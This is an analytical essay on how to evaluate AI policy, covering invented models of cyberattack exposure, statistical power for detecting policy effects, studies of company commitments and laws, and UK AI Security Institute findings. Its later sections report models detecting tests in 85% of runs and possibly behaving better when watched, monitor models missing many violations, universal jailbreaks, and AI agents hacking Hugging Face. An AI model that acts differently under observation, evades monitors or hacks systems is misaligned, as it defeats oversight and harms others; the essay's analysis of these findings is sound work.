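A useful measure is how long an attacker can exploit a newly published flaw. Once a flaw is public, attackers start building a working attack while defenders start installing the fix. If the attack takes *a* days to build and the fix takes *d* days to install, the attacker has a window of *d* − *a* days, or none if the defender is quicker. The average exposure also depends on *s*, the share of attackers with effective help from AI. All the numbers here are invented.

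| Quantity | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Days to build an attack without AI | 30 | 30 |
| Days to build an attack with AI | 10 | 4 |
| Days to install the fix | 20 | 12 |
| Share of attackers with effective AI help | 10% | 30% |
| Average exposure per flaw, in days | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Attackers without AI always arrive too late, so the average exposure is *s* × (*d* − *a*). In the first year this is 0.1 × 10, or 1 day. In the second it is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 days.

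Exposure rose because the share of attackers with AI help tripled. AI-assisted attackers became 60% faster and defenders only 40% faster, but the window for an AI-assisted attacker still shrank from 10 days to 8, so the difference in speedups doesn't explain the rise. If safeguards had held the share at 10%, exposure would have fallen to 0.8 days. The balance gets worse only if the share passes 12.5%, or one attacker in eight.

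The average time to install a fix can also hide long delays at a few organisations. Suppose that in the second year nine organisations in ten install the fix within 2 days, and the tenth, perhaps a hospital with old equipment, takes 102 days. The average is still 12 days, but the slow tenth are exposed for 98 days to attackers with AI and for 72 days to attackers without it. Average exposure across all organisations is 0.1 × (0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 72), or about 8 days.

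In that case, safeguards that cut the share of AI-assisted attackers from 30% to 10% would reduce average exposure only from 8.0 days to 7.5. Most of the danger would come from slow repairs, whether or not the attackers used AI. Evaluators who studied only AI models would not discover this, because their tests don't cover hospitals.

Attackers need only one model that is good enough, whereas safeguards have to hold on every such model. Even if one company's filter holds for weeks, attackers can switch to another company's model, or to one they can download and run without any filter. Defenders can use the best models openly, but they cannot always act on what they learn, because installing a fix may mean shutting down a hospital's computers for a night.

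The assessment therefore includes how attackers choose their targets. Some want money and will pick the easiest target, so better defences at one bank may send them to another. A government's hackers may want one particular target and keep trying. A safeguard that adds a day of work to an attack might deter a thief but not a government's hackers.

Evaluation bodies already have some of the numbers.

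| Quantity needed | Do AI evaluators measure it? |
|---|---|
| Which hacking tasks a model can complete, and how fast | Yes, in capability findings |
| How long safeguards hold against skilled testers | Yes, in safeguard findings |
| How much a model speeds up a human attacker | Partly, through uplift studies |
| How much AI speeds up a defender's repairs | Rarely, because the work takes place inside other organisations |
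| How many attackers use AI, and which models | No; each developer sees only the use of its own service |
| How long organisations take to install fixes | No; security firms and government agencies collect some of this |
| How many attacks succeed, and what they cost | No; victims, insurers and police hold partial records |

The result depends most on the missing numbers. If evaluators knew only that between 5% and 40% of attackers had AI help, exposure in the second year of the simpler example would be between 0.4 and 3.2 days. The first year's figure of 1 day falls inside that range, so they could not tell whether exposure had risen or fallen. They could still report that it rose if more than one in eight attackers had AI help and fell if fewer did, and that a minister who wants to know which happened should find out how attackers get their models.

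That would be a diagnosis in Marshall's sense. The evaluators would judge how well filters and repairs work together, including where the government's own rules leave a gap, without saying how much exposure is too much or which rule to change. They could not credit a law with any improvement, because the comparison shows how the balance has moved but not why. They would also need records from insurers, police and rival developers, none of whom has to share them with a testing institute.

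Existing efforts to compare countries' AI do not cover this. In 2023, American senators introduced a bill to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would compare the United States with other countries in technologies such as AI. The Pentagon also funds "Net Technical Assessments" of emerging technologies to inform its investments, according to HigherGov. Both concern competition between nations, so a country could lead in either comparison while its hospitals remained open to attack.

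## Can anyone tell whether an AI policy is working?

The invented assessment of cyberattacks could show whether exposure had risen or fallen, but not whether any law had caused the change. People who want evaluation bodies to stick to description think this is usually the case, because evaluators lack the evidence to judge policy. That claim is hard to test because asking whether a policy is working can mean several different things, some much easier to find out than others.

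### Three questions about a measure

British officials plan their evaluations with the UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), a Treasury manual. It separates process evaluation, which examines how people delivered a measure, from impact evaluation, which estimates what changed and how much of the change the measure caused. In AI policy it helps to split impact in two, because a measure can change how companies behave without making anybody safer. That leaves three questions:

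1. Did companies and officials carry out the measure?
2. Did it change what developers do?
3. Did it reduce harm?

Suppose all 10 of the country's AI developers file the reports on their safeguards that the invented law requires, and 3 strengthen their filters first because they don't want to describe weak ones. The developers have complied with the law, and it has changed what some of them do. But if the people who wanted dangerous answers then switch to a foreign model with no filter, the law has not reduced harm.

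An inspector can count the reports, but concluding that the law caused the 3 stronger filters requires a judgement about the policy's effect. To assess harm, an analyst also has to know what the users did next. The manual also covers value for money, which compares a measure's benefits with its costs, so it requires an estimate of the benefits.

### The missing comparison

A measure's counterfactual is what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this, so researchers estimate it from people the measure did not reach, such as the internet-only group in the virus trial by Hong and colleagues. When researchers cannot assign people to groups at random, they look for a group that resembles the affected one and adjust for known differences.

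Good comparison groups are hard to find for AI policies, partly because so few companies build the most advanced models. Governments also don't choose at random which developers a law covers, and even if one did, chance could explain the results with only 10 developers. Suppose a government applied a new law to 5 of the 10, chosen at random, and 4 of those 5 added a filter, while only 2 of the other 5 did. If the same 6 developers would have added a filter without the law, random selection would still have put at least 4 of them under it 26% of the time.

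The rules also overlap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists laws or bills on the most advanced models in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. European obligations have applied to many of the same companies since August 2025. If a developer publishes a better framework in 2026, the reason could be any of these rules, an embarrassing incident or a demanding customer.

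AI models and the number of people using them keep changing. Suppose growing use would have doubled incidents from 4 to 8 a year, but a new policy halved that to 4. An analyst would see 4 incidents a year both before and after the policy, and might conclude that it did nothing.

Voluntary measures are also hard to evaluate because companies choose whether to join. A company may sign a code of practice because it already does most of what the code requires, so any difference between signatories and other companies may have existed before the code.

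### How long an analyst would have to wait

The severe harms that matter most are rare, so evidence about whether a policy reduces them accumulates slowly. Suppose serious AI incidents happen 4 times a year on average, and a new policy halves that rate. An analyst who counts 4 incidents in the year before the policy and 2 in the year after can't be confident that it worked, because the count would drop by 2 or more about 29% of the time even if the policy had no effect.

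She will therefore announce a fall only if one that large would occur by chance at most 5% of the time under a useless policy (a one-sided 5% level). She also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real halving (80% power). To calculate how many years of data she needs, she assumes that incidents happen independently and at a constant rate within each period, so the variance of a count equals its expected value.

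1. Over *T* years on each side, she expects 4*T* incidents before the policy and 2*T* after it. The expected difference is 2*T*.
2. The variances of the two counts add up to 4*T* + 2*T* = 6*T*, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(6*T*).
3. The 5% level puts her cut-off 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For 80% power, the expected difference has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations above the cut-off, which makes 2.487 in all.
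4. Setting 2*T* = 2.487 × √(6*T*) gives *T* = 2.487² × 6 ÷ 4, or about 9.3 years.

She needs about nine years of records from before the policy and nine from after it, and would expect about 37 incidents in the first period and 19 in the second. If the policy began in 2026, her records would have to go back to about 2017, and she would have her answer in 2035.

Halving incidents is a large effect. If the policy cut them by only a quarter, from 4 a year to 3, the same calculation gives 43 years. Her assumptions are also generous. If one software flaw tends to cause incidents in pairs, the counts vary more and the wait to detect a halving doubles to almost 19 years. The incident rate is unlikely to stay constant for nine years when the models change every few months.

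If she stopped early, after three years on each side, she would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the halving, so she would probably report no significant fall. The UK government's manual warns that small studies can make a useful policy look useless, and tells evaluators to calculate beforehand how much data they need.

The analyst could get an answer faster by counting more common events, such as minor incidents and near misses. If the policy cut those from 40 a year to 20, she would need only about 11 months of data from before the policy and 11 months from after it. But she would have to assume that near misses and disasters have the same causes, so that a policy that reduces one also reduces the other.

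### What research has found so far

Researchers have mostly studied whether companies did what they promised or what a law required. They know less about whether any of these promises or laws changed companies' behaviour, and none of the findings below measures a reduction in harm.

| Measure | Did companies carry it out? | Did it change what they did? | Did it reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
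| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partly | Probably, for some first-time publishers | Unknown |
| California's SB 53 | Disputed for at least one company | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU Code of Practice | Regulators have begun to ask | No clear difference in transparency | Unknown |
| American chip export controls | Yes, with leaks | Yes | Disputed |

**Voluntary promises.** In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight promises to the White House on matters such as testing and security, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

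Companies scored worst on the promise to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper's summary gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure is possible. The promise has three indicators, and no company met all three, so the other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

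Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero may mean only that a company keeps its security arrangements private. A high score doesn't prove that the promises changed what a company did, either. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason for doing so. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many because they make neither. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the next eight, but the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the promises better. The scores therefore measure only whether companies visibly kept their promises.

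At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that twelve did and six others that had promised did not. A few of the twelve would have had a framework anyway. Anthropic, for example, published its first in 2023. For smaller companies that had never published one, the promise is the most likely explanation, though nobody has tested this.

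Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover only the written frameworks, so they don't measure whether companies follow them. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had led people to expect. A company could also score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch anything. The researchers work at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework that came third, as they disclose in the paper.

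**California.** The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation if they breach the framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policies. So one fair test of SB 53 is whether officials and the public learn more than they did before.

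Developers have to report most incidents within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to the law firm DWT (2025). The security company ObjectSecurity notes that officials must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Those summaries cannot be used to compare incidents before and after the law, because the state did not collect such reports earlier.

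Compliance is also hard to verify. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that outsiders can hardly confirm what a developer reports about its internal use of AI unless they can see its systems. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, a possible breach of the law. The accusation concerns compliance, and it would take a different kind of evidence to show that the law had made OpenAI or anyone else more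 careful.

Developers may also rewrite the frameworks that the law holds them to. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions. Companies did not clearly announce 64% of the important changes, and their accounts of the revisions gave no hint of 30% of them. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

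A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 items, but no second person coded the items independently. California and the EU both impose duties on developers that revise a framework, but neither requires them to list every change. Zhu's study shows why such a list would help. It cannot show that the laws failed, because it does not compare frameworks under a legal duty with frameworks without one.

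**The European Union.** Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026, the EU gained the power to enforce those rules, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

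Some of the rules still need interpreting, so compliance with them is hard to check. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines what it means for companies to assign responsibility for managing risk under the Code.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, offers a rare comparison between companies that signed the Code and companies that did not. It scored 39 models on transparency, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories' models averaged 27.6 and the rest 26.3. Signatories did better on explaining how people should use a model, by 63.0% to 46.8%, and worse on training data, by 45.1% to 51.2%. The paper concludes that signing does not result in greater transparency about matters such as training data. The evidence does not establish this, because companies chose whether to sign and the two groups differed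 in other ways. Companies that did not sign released more models for anyone to download, which forces a developer to disclose some details. The Code could therefore have raised or lowered transparency without the comparison showing it.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the AI Act and found that they were rare. Developers who claimed to comply mostly wrote about who was responsible, not how they had complied.

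**Chip export controls.** In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China to slow China's AI development, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The controls have changed behaviour. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), they raised Chinese developers' costs, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built two well-known models with a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

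Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI is a separate question. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that they are leaky and less effective than Washington might like. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article suggesting that they may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. It also cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation, but that finding concerns a feared side effect of the policy, not its main aim. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) analyses the performance gaps that denying chips might create, but does not measure what the policy has done.

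To judge whether the chip controls are working, an analyst would need to know how good Chinese models would be if their makers could have bought any chip. Even the data on existing computing power are incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a database that covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing power, and suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive. The policy also kept changing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) records that a broader set of controls was issued in January 2025, but the new administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect.

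### Methods that do not wait for harm

Evaluators can learn something about a policy without waiting for a disaster. If a law requires a safeguard, the law can work only as well as the safeguard does, so comparing a model with and without the safeguard tests one part of the law.

Outside the laboratory, introducing a measure in stages can show what would have happened without it. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups receive the measure one after another in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. For example, a developer could switch on a new filter for another random fifth of its accounts each week and compare rates of misuse between accounts with and without it. The comparison is between accounts, so the small number of developers doesn't matter.

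Analysts can sometimes estimate a law's effect by comparing places, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose incidents rise from 10 to 12 in a state that passes a law, and from 10 to 18 in a similar state that doesn't. If the two would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law prevented about 6 incidents. The method would work poorly for California's SB 53, because a developer that improves its model for California will probably sell the same model in Texas, so the comparison state would benefit too.

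Investigators can also learn from a single incident which protections were in place, whether each one worked, and whether a rule would have made a difference. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That one incident was enough to show a gap in the law, without years of data. By late August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But investigators study failures, and an attack that a safeguard quietly stopped may leave nothing to investigate.

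Analysts can also write down each step by which a policy should work, and check the steps one at a time. The UK government's manual calls this a theory of change. For a law that makes developers report on their safeguards, the steps and some invented figures might be:

- 80% of dangerous questions go to models that the law covers.
- The developers that receive 90% of those questions file an honest report.
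- Developers that receive 30% of the questions left after that step strengthen their filters because of it.
- A stronger filter stops 90% of the dangerous answers that used to get through.

Multiplying the four gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9, so the law would remove about 19% of the dangerous answers, provided that nobody switched to a model the law didn't cover. Perfect reporting would raise this only to about 22%, while doubling the share of developers who improved their filters would raise it to 39%. A minister who wanted a better result should therefore worry more about why so few reports lead to a change than about missing reports.

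Analysts can find a weakness in a law before its effects are known. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to disclose their training data. Violations carry a penalty of up to $2,500 each, while an honest disclosure could expose a developer to a much more expensive copyright claim. A rational developer might therefore choose to break the law. Under the EU's AI Act, a breach of the transparency rules can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which gives developers a stronger reason to comply.

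Sometimes the order of events is enough to identify a cause without a control group. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how the American government ordered an AI company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

However, as the Treasury's manual accepts, tracing steps can show that a policy contributed to a change but not precisely how much. The figures in the example above would be estimates, and the 30% would be the hardest to get because it depends on why companies made their decisions.

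The claim that evaluators lack the evidence to judge policy is therefore right about harm, at least for now, because nobody can show that an AI law has prevented a disaster. But the claim is too strong about whether companies kept their promises and whether a measure changed behaviour. Evidence on promises exists, but much of it is in the companies' own files, so the obstacle is access. Analysts can partly answer whether a measure changed behaviour by using interviews, dated documents and comparisons between early and late adopters.

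### How much proof to demand

If evidence of reduced harm takes a decade or more to emerge, a government that insists on it before acting will do nothing for that long. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s demanded more evidence to play down urgency and delay regulation.

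The incident calculation strengthens their case in one respect. Nobody can collect data on a policy's effects until somebody has tried the policy, so an official who demands proof before acting is asking for the impossible. Governments can use other kinds of evidence in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid the groundwork for SB 53's approach, used historical cases, modelling and simulation as well as empirical research.

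The reply is that a policy nobody evaluates can fail for years without anyone noticing. According to *Trust but Verify*, one half of the evidence dilemma is that governments that act too soon may entrench policies that don't work. A useless rule still costs companies money, and it may persuade the public that somebody has dealt with the problem. If a law produced well-written frameworks but companies quietly weakened the promises in them, anyone who judged the law by counting frameworks would think it had succeeded.

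Evaluation also doesn't happen automatically. Britain requires reviews of some regulations after they take effect, and some regulations expire or come up for review on a fixed date. Even so, the British government needed an action plan to improve the coverage and quality of evaluation for its largest projects, according to its *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan*.

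The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one is discussing whether to start a policy and the other whether to keep it. Casper and colleagues want regulation designed to gather evidence, and set out 15 goals for it. A government could record current conditions, introduce a measure on modest evidence, and set a date for deciding whether to continue it.

It could also accept weaker proof when that date comes. If the analyst tolerated a 20% chance of praising a useless policy, instead of 5%, she would need about four years of records on each side instead of nine. That is Douglas's choice between two kinds of mistake, and the right answer depends on how much harm each would do. A mistaken incident-reporting rule creates some unnecessary paperwork, but the reports are still useful evidence. A mistaken ban on training larger models could delay medical and scientific progress by years,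 so the case for imposing one on thin evidence has to rest on how bad the harm it is meant to prevent might be.

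## What government institutes now say about whether protections work

Government testers have started to say whether the protections on AI models are good enough, without waiting for proof that any law has reduced harm. In December 2025 AISI published an overview of its test results that dealt almost entirely with capabilities and safeguards. Less than a year later, its directors told the Prime Minister that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable AI. In the United States, government testers compared Chinese and American models, and the commerce secretary added a verdict to the scores.

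The AI Security Institute's description of its purpose allows for this shift. Its founding paper ruled out regulating, but the institute now says on its website that it works with others "to shape global policymaking".

### Two years of test results

For the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers measured models' hacking skills on tasks at four levels, from novice to expert. They also compared how well models and PhD-level experts write laboratory protocols, and looked for the skills a model would need to speed up AI research or copy itself to other computers.

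According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. One model finished an expert task that a person might need ten years' experience to do. The length of the hacking tasks that models could finish alone was doubling every eight months, a rate of eightfold growth in two years.

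AISI saw early signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models it tested did harm spontaneously. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. AISI's finding was about older models, so the hack does not disprove it, but officials who relied on it in the summer of 2026 would have been reassured by outdated evidence.

AISI's red-teamers found some way past the protections of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. But they needed much longer to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, in the newer generation of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

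This safeguard finding covers who attacked and how long they took, but it does not mean that harm fell 40-fold. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. If the search takes 10 minutes and 1,000 people use the method, that is less than a second of expert time per user. A search 40 times as long still takes only 24 seconds per user. How quickly the developer notices and blocks the method may matter more, and the red-teamers' hours do not measure that.

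AISI did not present any of this as policy recommendations. In the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK government called the report a shared evidence base that would inform policy decisions.

The factsheet also contains claims that AISI's tests could not establish. The government wrote that AISI's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems", which is a judgement about the effect of its own programme. Some evidence supports this claim. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and when a developer fixes a flaw that AISI reported, an analyst can trace the improvement to AISI. But nobody has shown how many of those flaws the developers would have found themselves.

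The government used the same factsheet to defend having existing regulators respond to AI in their own fields instead of imposing "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". Jailbreak tests provide no evidence about which approach is better. Narayan, the AI minister, said the report showed how seriously the UK takes responsible AI development, although the testers had evaluated models, not government policy. Jade Leung, who stressed the importance of independent evaluation, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, a combination that would have worried Kent.

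### The practices "most urgently needed"

In September 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. AISI responded on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which said that rapid progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". In saying this, AISI was judging whether the protections companies were using were adequate.

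AISI then set out the new practices and controls it considered "most urgently needed". That ranking means the post contains recommendations, mainly for developers. An honest broker in Pielke's sense would have listed possible practices with their benefits and drawbacks, without ranking them.

AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It can recommend a practice without any power to impose it, which is easy to forget in arguments about its remit. AISI hopes that agreed best practice will later inform formal technical standards. If it does, advice that companies are free to ignore in 2026 could become part of a standard that customers or regulators expect them to meet.

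### The letter of 29 November 2026

Seven weeks after that post, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) discusses the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors without human involvement.

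Some of their evidence came from the companies. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day they work, up from half a day at the start of the year.

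AISI's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the rest. The table sorts the main statements by kind.

| Statement in the letter | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs | Capability finding |
| Checking another model's work for known safety violations, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19%, or 51% when it could read that model's reasoning | Safeguard finding |
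| AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and this is speeding up development | A fact about the industry, outside the six kinds |
| Nobody knows a method that ensures a model always acts as its developers intend | A claim about the state of the science |
| There is no reliable evidence that current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | Adequacy judgement |
| On the current course, capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control AI | Forecast |
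| Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive only once it has begun | Forecast, and an argument against waiting |

The 19% and 51% figures are evidence about a safeguard because developers use AI models to monitor other AI models, which produce too much output for people to read. ai-monitor reports that an automated system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts and that people read about 50 of them. A monitor that misses half of the known violations is a weak protection. Surprisingly, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse with more information, perhaps because the other model's reasoning made its conduct look justified. Judging a monitor also requires its false alarm rate, since one that flagged every transcript would miss nothing and be useless.

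The 85% figure affects every other test of the model, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 85% of runs, evaluators will record violations in 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 10%, or about 2.4% of runs. Users, whose requests rarely look like tests, would see a rate close to 10%. AISI's testers had tried to disguise their tests, according to ai-monitor. When they report that models often recognize the tests anyway, they are judging their own methods, and no other body is better placed to do that.

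### What "no reliable evidence" means

Press reports quote the adequacy judgement in two forms. In The Straits Times, de Zoete and Burnikell write that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Faisal quotes a stricter version, with no reliable evidence that the techniques "can ensure the safety of more capable systems". A technique could meet the first standard and fail the second, just as a car's brakes can be adequate without ensuring that it never crashes.

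Both versions assume a level of acceptable risk, but none of the published quotations states one. The directors could answer that they can call the evidence inadequate without choosing a limit, if it is too weak to satisfy any limit a reasonable government might set. That would be a good answer if they had given it, because it would show Burnham how far the judgement depended on their values.

The sentence also leaves open whether the techniques will fail, because nobody could have tested them on systems that nobody has built. The best available evidence would be a trend. For example, if monitors missed fewer violations with each new generation of models, that would be a reason to expect them to cope with the next one. The reported miss rates cover only one model, so they show how badly a monitor can do but not whether monitors are getting better or worse.

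AISI did find that safeguards against jailbreaks were improving. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* and the letter are consistent, because a filter that stops a stranger from misusing a model doesn't stop the model from misleading its own developer. But someone who remembered only the report's headline finding would have been badly prepared for the letter.

Choosing to tell a prime minister that evidence is missing also puts the burden of proof on people who think the techniques are adequate. The reasoning resembles Rudner's, since it demands proof because a wrong assumption of safety could be disastrous. Somebody more worried about delaying useful AI could instead ask for evidence that the techniques will fail. The monitoring results support the directors' position here, since they are evidence of failure in a model that already exists.

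De Zoete and Burnikell hedge their forecast much more. Self (2026), in the Politics.co.uk article *Burnham*, quotes them as writing that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. "Could" is consistent with a probability of either 5% or 90%. An American intelligence analyst following Directive 203 would have had to be more precise. If de Zoete and Burnikell could not give even a rough range, it would have helped Burnham to know that.

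The words "on the current course" make the forecast similar to one of Kendall's contingent predictions, because they imply that someone could change the course. The quoted sentence does not name the factors that could change it, but AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, covers some of them. It describes actions that developers could take and evidence that would help governments keep track, and notes that progress could slow down.

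### Does the letter judge any policy?

The sentences that Reuters, Self and Faisal quote from the letter do not mention a law, a safety framework or a voluntary commitment, and they include no recommendation to the government. As reported, the letter therefore contains no finding on compliance and no judgement about whether a policy worked.

The letter still has consequences for policy because companies' safety frameworks promise protections that rely on the techniques the directors discuss. If nobody has reliable evidence that those techniques will be adequate for much more capable models, the promised protections also lack that evidence. The letter provides much of the answer to Chi Onwurah's question about voluntary commitments, but readers have to work out the rest themselves.

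ai-monitor takes a much stronger message from it. The blog argues that European and international rules apply only when a company releases a model, while companies use their strongest models internally for months beforehand, so regulation arrives too late by design. It presents this as the most politically explosive part of the letter, but quotes no sentence in which the directors criticise a law. The point about internal use is a reasonable ground for concern, and the verdict on regulation appears to be the blogger's own.

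The directors close with a forecast that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive only after the acceleration has begun. This is the closest the letter comes to advice, because it implies that a government that waits for such evidence may act late. Self quotes the passage as the letter's conclusion, and it is one side of the evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The directors do not say what acting early would involve, which could be anything from new reporting rules to a limit on training.

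### How Burnham used the letter

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and on 30 November he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He read out the main forecast with its full hedge, including the words "highly uncertain". The hedges in the 2002 estimate on Iraq were not treated as well.

Burnham dropped the hedge when he spoke. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're at the tipping point". He also told the committee that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. That attack is a reason for better cyber defences, but it is weak evidence for the letter's forecast, which is about people losing control of AI, not misusing it.

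Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain leads it in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
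- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

AISI's letter raises a difficulty for the guardrail on control, because the institute's directors had just written that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If the G20 made the guardrail a condition for building advanced AI, no developer could prove today that it complied, but if it is only an aim, companies can sign up to it and change nothing. The letter is therefore most useful as a test of the Prime Minister's own proposal, and his office's announcement does not mention the problem.

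The guardrail on independent checks requires more than AISI's letter provided, because an expert who checks whether developers are managing their risks has to judge whether particular companies comply or whether their measures are adequate. Burnham offered companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation. AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would take it further into making recommendations.

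Burnham had publicly committed himself to standards in September, before de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to him, so their letter supported an existing policy. That commitment meets one of Rovner's two conditions for political pressure on analysts. The other is strong domestic opposition, but the clearest opponent in the press coverage was a foreign leader, President Trump, who had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Published reports give no sign that anyone pressed AISI towards its conclusion, and the letter's hedges suggest that its directors wrote what they believed. But the Prime Minister chose to publish this letter, and the public cannot know whether he would have asked AISI to publish one that contradicted him.

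Reuters, the Associated Press and Politics.co.uk reported no criticism of AISI for writing the letter. The directors gave their judgement of adequacy to the minister with the most authority to accept or reject it, and they left the choice of policy to him. That is a reply to the objection that unelected testers should leave such judgements to ministers. The letter did no obvious damage to the division of labour that the parliamentary committee wanted.

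### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

A year earlier the American centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models, so the government chose the subject. The centre has about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News.

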